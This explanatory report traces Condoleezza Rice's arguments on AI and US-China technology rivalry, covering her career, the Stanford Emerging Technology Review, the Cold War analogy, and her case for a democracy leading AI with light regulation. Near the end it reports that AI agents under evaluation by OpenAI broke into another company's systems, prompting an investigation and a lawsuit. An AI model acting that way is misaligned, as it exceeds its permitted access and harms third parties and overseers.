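# Condoleezza Rice on AI and US-China Technology Competition

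## What does Condoleezza Rice say about AI and China, and from what position?

Condoleezza Rice is an American political scientist and former secretary of state who now directs the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University. Since 2020 she has argued in essays, speeches and interviews that artificial intelligence (AI) and several related technologies will be a main source of national power, that the United States and China are competing to lead in them, and that a democracy has to win.

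Rice (2024) made her strongest statement about technology competition with China in *The Perils of Isolationism*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. She predicted that "transformative technologies will be the most important source of national power" and called the contest a "technological arms race". She wrote that Washington can slow Chinese progress but not stop it, and so has to run "fast and hard". In the essay, winning means staying ahead, and she doesn't specify an end point.

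In the essay, the winner Rice has in mind is "the United States and other democracies". But at an event in the US Capitol in January 2026, she said that leadership in these technologies "needs to be with the United States of America", the Hoover Institution reported. The difference may be small in practice. By June 2026 she was telling financial executives that AI is a two-horse race, according to the trade publication Funds Society (2026), and the United States is the only democracy that could win such a race.

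### The terms she uses

Rice uses "frontier technologies" for the newest technologies that she expects to decide national power. In her 2024 essay, she lists AI, quantum computing (machines that calculate by exploiting quantum physics), synthetic biology (engineering living organisms), robotics and advances in space, and leaves the list open-ended. By her account, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping declared in 2017 that China would surpass the United States in these fields by 2035.

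AI gets most of the attention, and Rice thinks too much of that attention is on AI alone. In Washington "they've all learned to spell AI now", she joked in an interview for *The future of emerging technologies*, a Stanford Engineering podcast episode. She thinks much of what matters is "AI, and", meaning AI combined with biology, robotics or some other field.

Advanced chips are the most capable semiconductors, and developers need large numbers of them to train and run leading AI models. Rice writes in her essay that Taiwan makes 90 percent of them, and she counts this dependence among the vulnerabilities that the United States discovered during the COVID-19 pandemic. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it, and here they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Rice partly credits these controls for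 the American lead.

Rice has warned that cheap Chinese open-weight models are spreading around the world faster than American ones, according to Funds Society. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model because its developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Funds Society called these models "open-source", as journalists often do, but strictly, an open-source model would also come with its code and enough information about its training for others to rebuild it. Few developers publish that much.

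### From Soviet studies to the Hoover Institution

Rice studied states first and came to technology late. She holds a doctorate in political science from the University of Denver, arrived at Stanford at twenty-five and made her name as a specialist on the Soviet Union. Her most recent book on the subject, written with the historian Philip Zelikow and published in 2019, is about the choices that ended the Cold War. That training shows in her argument about China, which she regularly compares with the Soviet Union, usually to show how different China is.

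Rice was national security adviser to President George W. Bush from 2001 to 2005 and secretary of state from 2005 to 2009, and she dealt directly with Beijing in both jobs. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot hit an American reconnaissance plane and forced it down, and China detained the crew on Hainan Island. Washington could not reach senior Chinese leaders for three days. Rice recalls in the 2024 essay that she eventually tracked down her Chinese counterpart at a barbecue in Argentina and had the Argentines take a phone to him.

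She also served while the United States was still pursuing integration, the policy of bringing China into the world economy in the hope that it would liberalise politically as well. In 2005 her deputy, Robert Zoellick, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in that economy. She now describes the policy, which her own department practised, as a bet that failed.

Rice returned to Stanford in 2009 as a professor of political science and a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, and became Hoover's director in September 2020. She also sits on the advisory council of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), according to her HAI profile, *Condoleezza Rice*. Her expertise is in how great powers behave, not in technology, and she relies on colleagues to understand what AI can do. She told the Stanford podcast that no other think tank in the country has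 the world's best computer scientists within a fifteen-minute walk.

### The Stanford Emerging Technology Review

The formal product of that arrangement is the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR), an annual report on ten technologies for policymakers and business leaders. Rice chairs the project with Jennifer Widom, dean of Stanford's School of Engineering, and Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Hoover. Rice said on the podcast that it began with open lunches for scientists and engineers who wanted officials and the public to understand their work, and that more of them came than she had expected. A faculty council now advises on what is new. Its members include Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who helped found HAI. Li sometimes replies "you mean the six-week frontier" when Rice asks her what is on the frontier.

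The Hoover Institution, the School of Engineering and HAI produce the report together, drawing on more than one hundred scholars in forty departments and research institutes. Hoover's announcement of the 2026 edition, the third, lists ten fields: AI, biotechnology (with synthetic biology), cryptography and computer security, energy, materials, neuroscience, quantum technologies, robotics, semiconductors and space. The quantum chapter is new, and lasers, included in an earlier edition, are no longer listed. Rice says the editors put the fields in alphabetical order to avoid ranking them, because all ten matter and affect one another.

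Each chapter covers the basic science of a field, recent advances, what to watch for over the next few years, and the technical, legal and regulatory questions it raises. The readers are policymakers. In the year before the 2026 edition, SETR's experts briefed senior officials in the White House, Congress, federal departments and the intelligence agencies, and ran boot camps for congressional staff. Widom said at the launch that about a third of officials' questions had concerned AI when she first took the project to Washington two years earlier, and that "now it seems to be 95% AI."

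Rice told the launch audience that SETR "is not about policy recommendations"; it is meant to help people make better policy by understanding the technologies. The project does assume that the United States should lead. The first of its three guiding observations is that American leadership in innovation matters, and the second is that universities are essential because they do fundamental research without regard to profit. In her essays and interviews, Rice says what she herself would do about export controls, regulation and research money.

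### Where she has made the case

Rice first addressed the subject publicly on 30 June 2020, when, as Hoover's incoming director, she interviewed Li at an event sponsored by Hoover and HAI. According to the edited highlights in Stanford HAI's *Ensuring America's Innovation with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Rice gave her own view that keeping the global technology lead was critical to national security. She then asked about a worry she attributed to other people, that China might pull ahead because machine learning needs large amounts of data and China lacks American privacy concerns. Li answered that data was only one driver of progress.

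Three months later, on 29 September 2020, Rice opened an online conference on "digital authoritarianism". She had become director only weeks before. In her speech, she took the position that the winner of the technology race would have "a leg up on shaping the international system". The Hoover Institution's account of the speech mixes quotation with paraphrase. The conference was about China's use of AI against its own citizens, and she focused on surveillance.

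Her two essays, both available in full, came next. She wrote the first, *The cold war holds lessons for America's rivalry with China*, with the historian Niall Ferguson. It appeared in *The Economist* in September 2023, and Hoover Digest (2024) reprinted it as "Cold Comfort". The essay is about alliances, deterrence and avoiding accidental war. It mentions AI once, as one of the technologies that could make a Chinese-American war more dangerous than a Soviet-American one would have been. *The Perils of Isolationism* followed on 20 August 2024. It comes closest to stating her thesis in writing, though technology takes up only a small part of a long essay that also covers Ukraine, Taiwan, Iran and American public opinion. She discussed it that autumn at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and in an interview that the Hoover Institution (2024) recorded on 17 October.

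In 2025 AI became central to Rice's public remarks. She appeared on Fox News on 14 February, days after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that governments should go easy on regulating AI. Coggins (2025) reported the interview the next day in *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*. Rice agreed with Vance that the United States was ahead. She also wanted the federal government to "keep and increase" its spending on frontier technologies and on universities where many breakthroughs happen.

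By July, Rice was worried about President Trump's crackdown on federal money for university research and had decided to speak up, according to Kantrowitz (2025) in *Condoleezza Rice*, an article for the newsletter *Big Technology*. She told him the country has no "Plan B" if it crushes that research.

Two longer conversations from this period are available as transcripts. In one, from the summer of 2025, the historian Andrew Roberts interviewed her for the Hoover Institution, and she explained why she rejects the label of a second Cold War. The other, the 300th episode of the Stanford podcast, has her fullest spoken account of how to win the race. She begins with what she calls the "enabling race" for energy, research and trained people. At the start of October she made the argument on *The Wall Street Journal*'s podcast *Bold Names*. The Hoover Institution's *Condoleezza Rice on the US vs.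 China* (2025) summarizes that interview in one paragraph, as advice to run hard and run fast and not to copy Europe's approach to regulation.

Rice spoke at the SETR launch in the Capitol on 28 January 2026, alongside Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican. The latest of these statements is from her talk that June at INSITE, an annual conference for financial advisers run by the bank BNY. BNY scheduled the conference for 1 to 4 June in Aurora, Colorado, with Rice on the main stage (BNY, 2026). Funds Society's report of her talk is largely paraphrase.

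Press paraphrases of Rice can get small details wrong. Funds Society reports that she dated Xi's declaration about frontier technologies to 2015, but her own essay says 2017, and the error could be hers or the reporter's. On the main points the press reports look accurate, because the same lines appear in the transcripts. For instance, her complaint that China would hide and lie about AI failures as it did about COVID appears in nearly the same words in the Fox interview, the Stanford podcast and the INSITE report.

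Rice's thesis barely changed between 2020 and 2026, but the danger she emphasized did. In 2020 she warned of a Chinese surveillance state that might export its methods. By 2026 she conceded that China had two advantages over the United States, the speed at which it adopts AI and the worldwide spread of its cheap models. She also warned Americans not to assume that everything China does is copying, citing DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model startled national security experts in early 2025.

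### Business interests

Rice has commercial interests alongside her university posts. She is a founding partner of Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel LLC, according to *Condoleezza Rice*, a speaker biography from the Copenhagen Democracy Summit. Her partners are former defence secretary Robert Gates, former diplomat Anja Manuel, and Stephen Hadley, who succeeded her as national security adviser. The author's note to Manuel's article in *China's New Technology Trap* describes the business as a strategic consulting firm that helps American companies navigate international markets.

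She also spent well over a decade on the board of C3 AI, which sells AI software to large organisations, including defence and intelligence customers. She joined in December 2009, according to InsiderTrades' *Condoleezza Rice Biography and Net Worth*. In June 2021 she sold 55,119 of her shares in the company for about $3.4 million and kept 84,608.

InsiderTrades still listed her as a director of C3 AI on 1 July 2026, but the company's *Board of Directors* page, which includes a member who joined in August 2026, does not list her. The company's own page is better evidence, so she has most likely left the board. Her other technology directorship, at the file-storage company Dropbox, ran from April 2014 to May 2021. InsiderTrades also lists her on the board of Makena Capital Management, an investment firm, but that entry may also be outdated because it comes from the same biography that lists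 her at C3 AI.

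## Does she think this is a new Cold War, and what does economic interdependence change?

Rice does not think the United States and China are in a second Cold War, mainly because China is part of the world economy in a way the Soviet Union never was. But she still draws lessons from the Cold War, and she thinks the present is more dangerous than it was.

### How her answer developed

In her September 2020 speech, Rice compared China with the Soviet Union but didn't give the US-China rivalry a name. She argued that China's use of AI and other new technologies was a far greater challenge than Soviet military ambitions had been, the Hoover Institution reported. The Soviet Union was the weaker opponent because its economy couldn't sustain those ambitions. She called it a military giant but a "technological midget", and said its technological deficit "eventually caught up with it".

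Three years later she and Ferguson left the question open. In their *Economist* essay, reprinted in Hoover Digest, they noted that many people spoke of a second Cold War and others rejected the analogy. They themselves claimed only that the two countries had little space for cooperation and a lot of room for conflict. Perhaps they couldn't agree on more than that. Ferguson thinks "Cold War II" has already begun. At a symposium with him in May 2024, Rice warned that historical analogies mislead where "the fundamentals are different", according to the Hoover Institution (2024).

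That August, Rice wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the current period "is not a Cold War redux" but is "more dangerous". A year later she described the essay as blunter than it was, telling a Stanford audience that she had written a piece "saying stop talking about a new Cold War", according to the transcript in the Hoover Institution's *Advancing Policy Through Dialogue* (2025).

### How China differs from the Soviet Union

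Speaking to Andrew Roberts for the Hoover Institution in 2025, Rice said that perhaps the most important difference between the Soviet Union and China is that the Soviet Union chose isolation, while China ended its isolation in the late 1970s. She added that international trade never accounted for more than 1 percent of Soviet GDP.

Hoover's report of the 2020 speech has a different version, in which the Soviet Union made up 1 percent of the *world's* GDP in the 1980s, which can't be right. In another Hoover Institution interview, Ferguson said that the Soviet economy at its peak was 44 percent of the size of the American one, after adjusting for differences in prices. The American economy was then at least a fifth of the world's, which would make the Soviet share about 9 percent. That share was probably lower by the 1980s, but nowhere near 1 percent. Since Rice has given the trade figure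 twice in almost the same words, the writer of the 2020 report may have garbled it. The trade figure is probably too low as well, because the Soviet Union traded heavily with its Eastern European allies, sold oil and gas to the West and bought grain from it. Still, the Soviet economy was far more closed than China's, which is enough to support Rice's argument.

Her second difference is technological. She told the Stanford audience that the Soviet Union was no technological competitor in any sense. Yet in the *Foreign Affairs* essay she compares the American reaction to Xi's technology goals with the shock of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. After Sputnik, she writes, Americans had to face the possibility of losing a technological race to their main adversary. The two claims are consistent only if they describe different times and fields. Soviet engineers led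 in rockets in the 1950s, but Soviet industry had fallen well behind in computing by the 1980s. Her 2020 wording, that the deficit "eventually" caught up with Moscow, allows for this. Her Stanford claim omits a useful lesson of Sputnik, that a much poorer country could get ahead in one important field.

The third difference is ideology. Moscow insisted that its allies copy Soviet communism, whereas China is "largely agnostic" about how other states govern themselves, Rice writes. Roberts objected that China and Russia both want to undermine democracy in the West. She answered that their real target was American power. In her view, China's indifference makes it a harder competitor, because it will offer a government aid in return for a port and ask nothing about human rights. Her description of China as indifferent is in tension with her 2020 warning about Beijing exporting its methods. The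 2024 essay makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that China is happy to sell surveillance technology to authoritarian states.

The last difference is territory. She told Peter Robinson in her October 2024 Hoover Institution interview that Washington and Moscow had no serious territorial conflict after the Berlin and Cuban crises. They fought through proxies in places like Angola and Nicaragua. China claims Taiwan, as well as islands and waters that American allies also claim, so American and Chinese forces could fight each other. But she is comparing the present with the calmer half of the Cold War; American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s. Proxy wars also continue. *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute commentary, describes them as "the norm" from Ukraine to the Red Sea.

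### The missing crisis channels

Rice would start with the risk of a military accident. She compares how Moscow and Beijing communicated with Washington during two crises in 2001. When American forces went on alert on 11 September, Vladimir Putin was already on the phone by the time she reached the White House bunker. He told her that he could see the alert, that Russian forces were standing down and that he was cancelling their exercises. Five months earlier, after the collision near Hainan, Beijing hadn't taken an American call for three days.

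Rice attributes the Russian response to habits formed during the Cold War, not to goodwill. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, she says, both sides decided that they did not want an accidental nuclear war. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger later worked out detailed procedures with Moscow, and those habits outlasted the Soviet Union. During the war in Georgia in 2008, the top American and Russian military officers stayed in contact so that American aircraft could fly Georgian troops home from Iraq without an incident.

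China has shown little interest in anything similar. Rice says its position has been that there will be no accident if the United States stops what it is doing. She welcomed the reopening of military contacts in 2024 but thought they fell far short of what was necessary. She also worries about nuclear weapons, because Washington and Moscow designed their rules for two countries and China has no comparable history of arms control.

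Rice goes too far when she writes that the United States and China have "none" of the measures that exist with Russia. The two countries agreed on a defence telephone line in 2008, while she was secretary of state, and on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. But a telephone line would not have helped in 2001, because nobody in Beijing would answer.

In July 2025 she said that preventing accidents should be very high on the agenda if Presidents Trump and Xi met. They have since met more than once. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI and new mechanisms on trade and investment among the results of their September meeting in Washington, but its summary doesn't mention any agreement on military accidents.

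### The argument over the label

Historians at the May 2024 symposium disagreed on these questions. Ferguson and Sergey Radchenko of Johns Hopkins University argued that a second Cold War is under way, mostly over technology, and that it could turn into armed conflict over Taiwan. Ferguson also thinks "Cold War II is worse" in economic terms because, by his measure, China's economy overtook America's in 2014, while the Soviet economy never came close to doing so.

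Rice rejects the label using much the same facts as Ferguson, and they disagree largely about what "cold war" means. For Ferguson, it is a type of contest that can happen again with a stronger opponent. Rice told Roberts that people have "a very specific thing in mind" when they say Cold War, which is the struggle with an isolated, ideological and economically weak Soviet Union. If they plan for that, they will be planning for a country unlike China.

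Daniel Sargent, a historian at the University of California, Berkeley, closely compared the US-Soviet and US-China relationships and argued for freeing the study of the present one from the "overbearing analogical influence" of the Cold War. He also warned against nostalgia. Rice makes a similar point when she writes that the comparison attracts Americans because they won. The warning applies to her as well, since she bases much of her hope about China on how the Cold War ended.

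### Five lessons, and George Kennan

She and Ferguson drew five lessons in 2023. The first is that allies matter, and both thought America had the better ones because Russia had become a liability to China. The second is that deterrence requires military capability that matches the rhetoric, and the third is that rivals should work to prevent accidental war. The fourth comes from Kennan. The fifth is that nothing is inevitable, so democracies have to deal with their own divisions and falling trust in their institutions.

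Kennan was the American diplomat in Moscow who sent Washington the "Long Telegram" in 1946. Rice sums up his advice as denying the Soviet Union the easy course of expansion until it had to face its internal contradictions. She watched that happen while on the White House staff from 1989 to 1991. She told Robinson that authoritarian regimes are "ultimately, fundamentally weak", and that the same may happen to China, though not soon.

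She sees specific contradictions in China. Births have fallen by more than half since 2016, and the fertility rate is approaching one child per woman. The party needs private companies but fears them as rival centres of power. In 2021 it cracked down on a world-leading online education industry because it couldn't reliably monitor the content. Xi courts foreign investors while his officials raid their offices. About a fifth of young people were out of work when she wrote, and some were "lying flat", doing what the regime asked without enthusiasm.

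These problems are real, but the Soviet precedent is a weak basis for predicting where they lead. It is a single case, and it took more than four decades. Rice also describes the Soviet Union as a closed economy with a technological deficit, while China is neither closed nor technologically weak. She has had to stretch Kennan's advice to fit China. She gave Robinson a list of three things to prevent, of which only the first is clearly Kennan's: Chinese expansion, the loss of America's position abroad and a Chinese victory in the technology race.

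The plan also depends on Americans staying engaged abroad for decades, which is the main subject of the 2024 essay. Foreign Affairs' podcast page, *The Middle East, China, and the Case Against American Isolationism* (2024), summarizes her argument as great powers "don't get to just mind their own business". A week after the essay appeared, a critic responded in the Libertarian Institute's *Condoleezza Rice Won’t Learn* (2024), taking her theme to be a fear that the United States will give up its role as "global hegemon". He wrote that a former secretary of state should in theory have argued this convincingly, and his title makes fairly clear that he thought she hadn't.

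In the essay, Rice predicts that without an active United States, Putin and Xi would defeat Ukraine and "move on to their next conquest". This is easier to defend for Putin, who has a record of invasions, than for Xi. She describes Xi's aims as narrower, chiefly Taiwan and the disputed seas, and says that China doesn't much mind how other countries are run. Those aims are dangerous, but they don't amount to a programme of conquest.

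### The integration bet

Rice describes China's integration into the world economy as an experiment. When Deng Xiaoping opened China, Washington could either integrate a huge country with a growing economy or try to isolate it. "What else were you going to do?" she asked Robinson, and she said integration was "probably" the right bet.

The bet had reasonable precedents. Robinson pointed out that South Korea and Taiwan had grown rich before they became democracies. In 1996, his and Rice's late Hoover colleague Henry Rowen predicted that China would be a democracy by about 2015, and Robinson recalled that nobody laughed at the prediction. The economic half of the bet succeeded for a long time. American trade with China grew about fivefold in the decade before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Chinese growth helped the whole world economy. Rice says Washington also expected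 China to protect intellectual property, open its markets and let foreign companies compete, but that China often didn't.

American officials used to argue that no country could have both economic liberalisation and political control. Rice told the Atlantic Council that Xi agreed and said, in effect, "Thank you very much. I'll take political control." In her account, he favoured state-owned companies and ended the term limits and collective leadership that had restrained his predecessors. American officials also came to see that "civil-military fusion", the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces, could turn American investment into Chinese military power.

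Robinson asked whether the trouble was communism or this particular communist, and she said both. Her best story supports blaming communism. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, once told her that China needed courts where people could make claims over land that party officials had taken. She remembers thinking that this meant an independent judiciary, which would conflict with total control. She concedes that Xi may have "read it right" because a party that gave up some control might have lost power, as Mikhail Gorbachev's did. If so, any Chinese leader determined to keep the party in power had reason to make the same choice, and the hope of political change was much weaker than it looked. The economic gains and the lack of a good alternative are the stronger part of her defence.

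Rice says Xi also changed China's technology goals. In her essay, she dates his vow to surpass the United States to 2017, whereas Funds Society reported the date as 2015, the year China launched an industrial plan called Made in China 2025. The 2017 date fits better. In July of that year, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in October Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would be among the world's leading innovators by 2035. Neither goal mentions the United States, so "surpass the United States" is Rice's interpretation.

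That's a fair gloss, but the ambition is older than Xi. In *A Global Contest for Power and Influence* (2020), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, dates China's effort to "chase and surpass" the United States through industrial plans to 2006. Premier Zhao Ziyang was already calling on China to "catch up and surpass" in 1983, according to the Al Majalla magazine article *China’s Long March to Technological Supremacy*. Rice seems to object partly to the announcement itself. She has asked Chinese friends why Xi would give such a speech, and she suggests in her essay he may have come to regret it, because it spurred Washington to push back.

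In 2020, the pandemic showed Americans that integration had left them reliant on China for rare-earth minerals and the ingredients of medicines, in addition to their dependence on Taiwan's chips. China had also taken the lead in batteries. Rice writes of a "sense of betrayal" among American leaders, which is a strange description because integration was a bet they had made and lost. She was more candid with Robinson, saying that companies had run their supply chains through China because it was efficient and that Washington hadn't paid enough attention. She suggested that the mistake may have been "too great of an integration" rather than integration itself.

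She also admits that supporters of globalisation, including herself, left people behind. They had a blind spot for Americans who lost their jobs, such as coal miners and steelworkers. Those workers did not like being told they should be happy with cheap Chinese goods. Coal is an odd example, since American miners lost work mainly to machines and natural gas. This time she wants serious spending on education and job training, partly because new technology will hurt workers who can't keep up.

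### What she would keep

Rice supports a partial decoupling. She wrote in 2024 that the separation in technology was "well underway" and didn't argue for reversing it. Outside technology, she wants trade and investment to continue. "The dream of seamless integration may be dead," she wrote, but she thought the world would be more stable if Beijing kept a stake in the international system. She opposes broad sanctions on China because they would cripple the American economy too, but she accepts targeted ones. She also wants talks about China's practice of producing more than its people consume and exporting the surplus, which hurts producers elsewhere.

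"I want to continue to have Chinese students in my classes," Rice said in July 2025, and she wants them in Stanford's laboratories as well. She acknowledges the security concerns but argues that American science gains from the students' work and that it's good for free countries if more people experience freedom. She sees the low morale of young Chinese as another reason to welcome them.

This line is hard to maintain, partly because the medicines, minerals and batteries that alarmed Washington in 2020 were mostly ordinary trade, so keeping technology apart would leave many of those dependencies in place. Rice also hopes that Beijing will let companies like Alibaba and Tencent flourish again, while warning that China hands civilian technology to its military. If she is right about that, the success of those companies would also help the Chinese military.

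The two governments are managing the relationship in short stretches. According to Stanford FSI's *Trump-Xi State Visit Kept the Bilateral Truce Alive* (2026), Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 extended their trade truce by two months but left problems including Taiwan and AI threats unresolved.

A Chinese stake in the system is less certain to prevent a war than Rice suggests. At the 2024 symposium, the historian Nicholas Lambert proposed a different comparison, with Britain and Germany between 1898 and 1914, which were rivals and major trading partners but still went to war. Lambert said Washington and Beijing should both work out how much even a short war would cost their economies.

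## Why does she want a democracy to win the AI race?

Rice wants a democracy to lead mainly because she expects AI to go wrong somewhere and would rather it happen in a country where people will find out. Her earlier reason, from 2020, is that the winner will have more say in how the world works.

### Mistakes in the open

Her main argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can foresee all the harm that AI will do, or all of its power.
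2. In an open society, hearings, journalism and public debate bring harms to light.
3. A closed society hides them, as she says China did with COVID.
4. So the country in the lead should be a democracy.

She already held all of these views by the autumn of 2024, when she told the Atlantic Council that authoritarians "hide the facts" and "won't answer questions". She put it most clearly a year later on the Stanford Engineering podcast, when she said that there will be mistakes, but "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy".

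Rice's argument is narrower than the belief that democracies are "safer stewards" of these technologies, which is how a Hoover Institution newsletter summarised her view in 2025. It doesn't require American companies to be more careful than Chinese ones, or American officials to be wiser. This is consistent with her low opinion of human wisdom. She says people have always been better at the knowledge part of technology than at the wisdom part, and gives the example of splitting the atom, which gave the world electricity, medical isotopes and the bomb.

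The fourth step doesn't quite follow from the other three. Both countries are building AI, and both will make mistakes. A democracy's lead helps only if new dangers tend to appear first in the leading country, where reporters can warn everyone else. That's plausible, since whoever builds the most capable system will usually be the first to see how it fails.

COVID is her evidence for the third step, and the early history supports her. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January 2020. The later history reflects less well on democracies, since more than a million Americans died even though journalists and congressional committees exposed American failures throughout the pandemic.

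AI research in China is also easier for outsiders to observe than the Wuhan outbreak was. Rice says computer scientists were not surprised by DeepSeek's model because, as Funds Society reported, "they were reading the academic papers". Researchers abroad can test China's open-weight models. But outsiders can't see a failed safety test or an accident inside a Chinese company, so her worry seems right in those cases.

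### Shaping the international system

In her 2020 speech, Rice said that technology is neutral, the Hoover Institution reported. She criticised an attitude in Silicon Valley that innovation is always good for society. She argued that a technology's effects depend on the values and institutions around it, and that rulers without such limits can "dream big". She said China had used its new wealth and its access to American innovation to build a surveillance state that leaves its people nowhere to hide. Beijing, she added, wanted to export this way of governing and to interfere in the politics of democracies. She said that if the "digital authoritarians" won the race, they would have an advantage in shaping the international system.

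On the podcast she explained how a technological lead can turn into lasting influence. A country that has bought its 5G network from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, will probably buy 6G from it too.

Winning the AI race would not end China's sales of surveillance technology, though. A government can watch its citizens with cameras and face-recognition software that are far less advanced than the best AI. Her Huawei example is about which country sells the most abroad, and that may not be the country with the best models.

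Rice conceded in 2020 that the lack of institutional limits gives authoritarians a strategic advantage, and she warned Americans not to respond by imitating China. The foreword to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (SETR), a report she co-chairs, is more optimistic. In it, the SETR team calls freedom the "fertile soil of innovation" and includes the freedom to admit that a research programme has failed. Both views may be right, because free societies can be better at discovery and slower at deployment. But if democratic checks slow things down, a race puts pressure on the institutions that Rice cites as her reason for wanting a democracy to win.

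### A light touch at home

Rice puts herself on "the light side of regulation" at home because regulators sometimes regulate what they don't understand. When Frederick Kempe, the Atlantic Council's president, reminded her in 2024 that Henry Kissinger had been quite worried about AI, she said she was "a little bit more of a techno-optimist", perhaps because she lives in Silicon Valley. She would use this period to educate policymakers, which is the purpose of SETR. She also wants a better understanding with Europe, where she sees a lot of the regulation and little of the innovation.

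She does not oppose all rules. She told Fox News in 2025 that "regulation will come" and asked only that it not stop American innovation.

If nobody can predict what AI will do, the companies building it can't either, so leaving matters to them is also a gamble, which weakens the case for regulatory restraint. A regulator would not need to know the harms in advance to require developers to let outsiders test a powerful model before its release.

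At the INSITE conference in June 2026, Rice proposed a framework to align the interests of the big infrastructure providers, the developers of frontier models and the federal government. It would aim to avoid "an AI 9/11" without slowing innovation.

Rice, who was national security adviser on 11 September 2001, told Andrew Roberts in her 2025 Hoover Institution interview that the attacks had seemed to come out of the blue. Some intelligence had mentioned aircraft, but she and her colleagues assumed that hijackers would hold a plane on the ground. Before Pearl Harbor, by contrast, Washington had "strategic warning" because it knew that relations with Japan were tense. By that distinction, an AI disaster would be more like Pearl Harbor, since warnings about AI are widespread. When Roberts suggested that the world wasn't ready for AI, she agreed and said "we better get ready".

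Funds Society gives only the outline of her framework. Google made a more detailed proposal the same month. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) suggested an independent organisation for the most advanced models, with industry backing and federal oversight. The organisation would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits.

Rice's Hoover colleague Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes Andy Hall's four ingredients of effective regulation in the American tradition: independent assessment by experts, a penalty for staying out, participation broad enough to prevent free-riding, and an outside authority, such as a court or regulator, to enforce the judgments. Rice's outline begins to meet the participation requirement by bringing the main parties together. Google's plan adds independent assessment, but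 a company could apparently decline an audit. Neither plan has an obvious penalty for developers that refuse to take part, though they are the most likely to cause Rice's "AI 9/11".

### American scepticism

Rice also told the INSITE audience that Americans are more sceptical of AI than any other population in the developed world. She blamed repeated claims that AI will destroy jobs, use too much energy and threaten people. She told a story about a friend's daughter, aged 11, who minded her manners when she used a chatbot. Her father reminded her that she was talking to software. The child explained that the machines would come for everyone one day, and that her courtesy would put her on a list of nice people.

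Ferguson cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI and 76 percent thought it needed regulation. Almost 80 percent of Trump voters wanted more regulation.

These figures are awkward for Rice because she values democracy for its public debate, and that debate has produced a public that wants more regulation than she does. She may be right that the public has heard too little about AI's benefits. But she shares some of the public's worries, and in the same talk she warned companies against laying off workers to replace them with AI agents.

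### When exposure comes too late

Hearings and journalism correct mistakes after they happen. That works well for a faulty product, which the maker can recall, but it does little good if the harm is irreversible, as it would be if someone used AI to design and release a lethal disease or if people lost control of a very powerful system. Rice has experienced the limits of such scrutiny herself. The 9/11 Commission questioned her publicly under oath in April 2004, two and a half years after the attacks.

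She has a partial answer. On the Stanford podcast, she said the way to avoid being surprised is to innovate rapidly, because adversaries won't stop. This would help against a surprise from China, but less against one from an American system, since faster development could make that kind of surprise more likely.

An American lead would also not stop China from building the same systems later. Rice accepts this, since she thinks Washington can only slow Chinese progress. Ferguson gives the example of Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. It could find serious security flaws in widely used software, including one that had been there for 27 years. Anthropic estimated that open-source models, foreign programs and uncontrolled actors would match Mythos within six to 18 months. In the meantime, it gave more than 50 large organisations early access so they could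 find weaknesses in their own systems. A lead of several months is valuable if people use it this way, but when it runs out, a closed society has the technology too and can hide whatever goes wrong.

How much this matters depends on the kind of race. In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) said that the United States is in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and the other towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rice's argument fits the commercial race better, because its harms will mostly arrive one at a time and people will still be around to investigate them. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control a superintelligence powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of strength. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*,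 Graylin, a technology executive, calls it a "false narrative" that the first country to reach human-level AI will rule the world. Rice has not said where her race ends, so she isn't committed to that narrative.

### Does racing weaken safety?

Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned in September 2026 that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff". Ferguson's paper gives a more specific example, in which President Trump gave the race with China as his reason for delaying a mild check on new models. In May 2026 he was due to sign an order creating a voluntary system for federal agencies to review advanced models before release. He postponed it, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to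 submit powerful new models 30 days before release.

Rice predicts that AI companies will face scrutiny in a democracy, and OpenAI did later in the year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). It's hard to imagine a Chinese province suing a leading Chinese AI company in the same way.

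But the investigation and the lawsuit both came after the break-in, and most federal commitments that might prevent another one are voluntary. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, called the White House's framework for suggested model testing "the right one", according to Axios (2026), which noted that cooperation is technically voluntary. Under an accord, also voluntary, that companies signed with President Trump in September, six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

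A state filed the lawsuit, which can force a company to answer. In March, the White House had asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, partly because that development has implications for foreign policy and national security.

### Competing and cooperating with China

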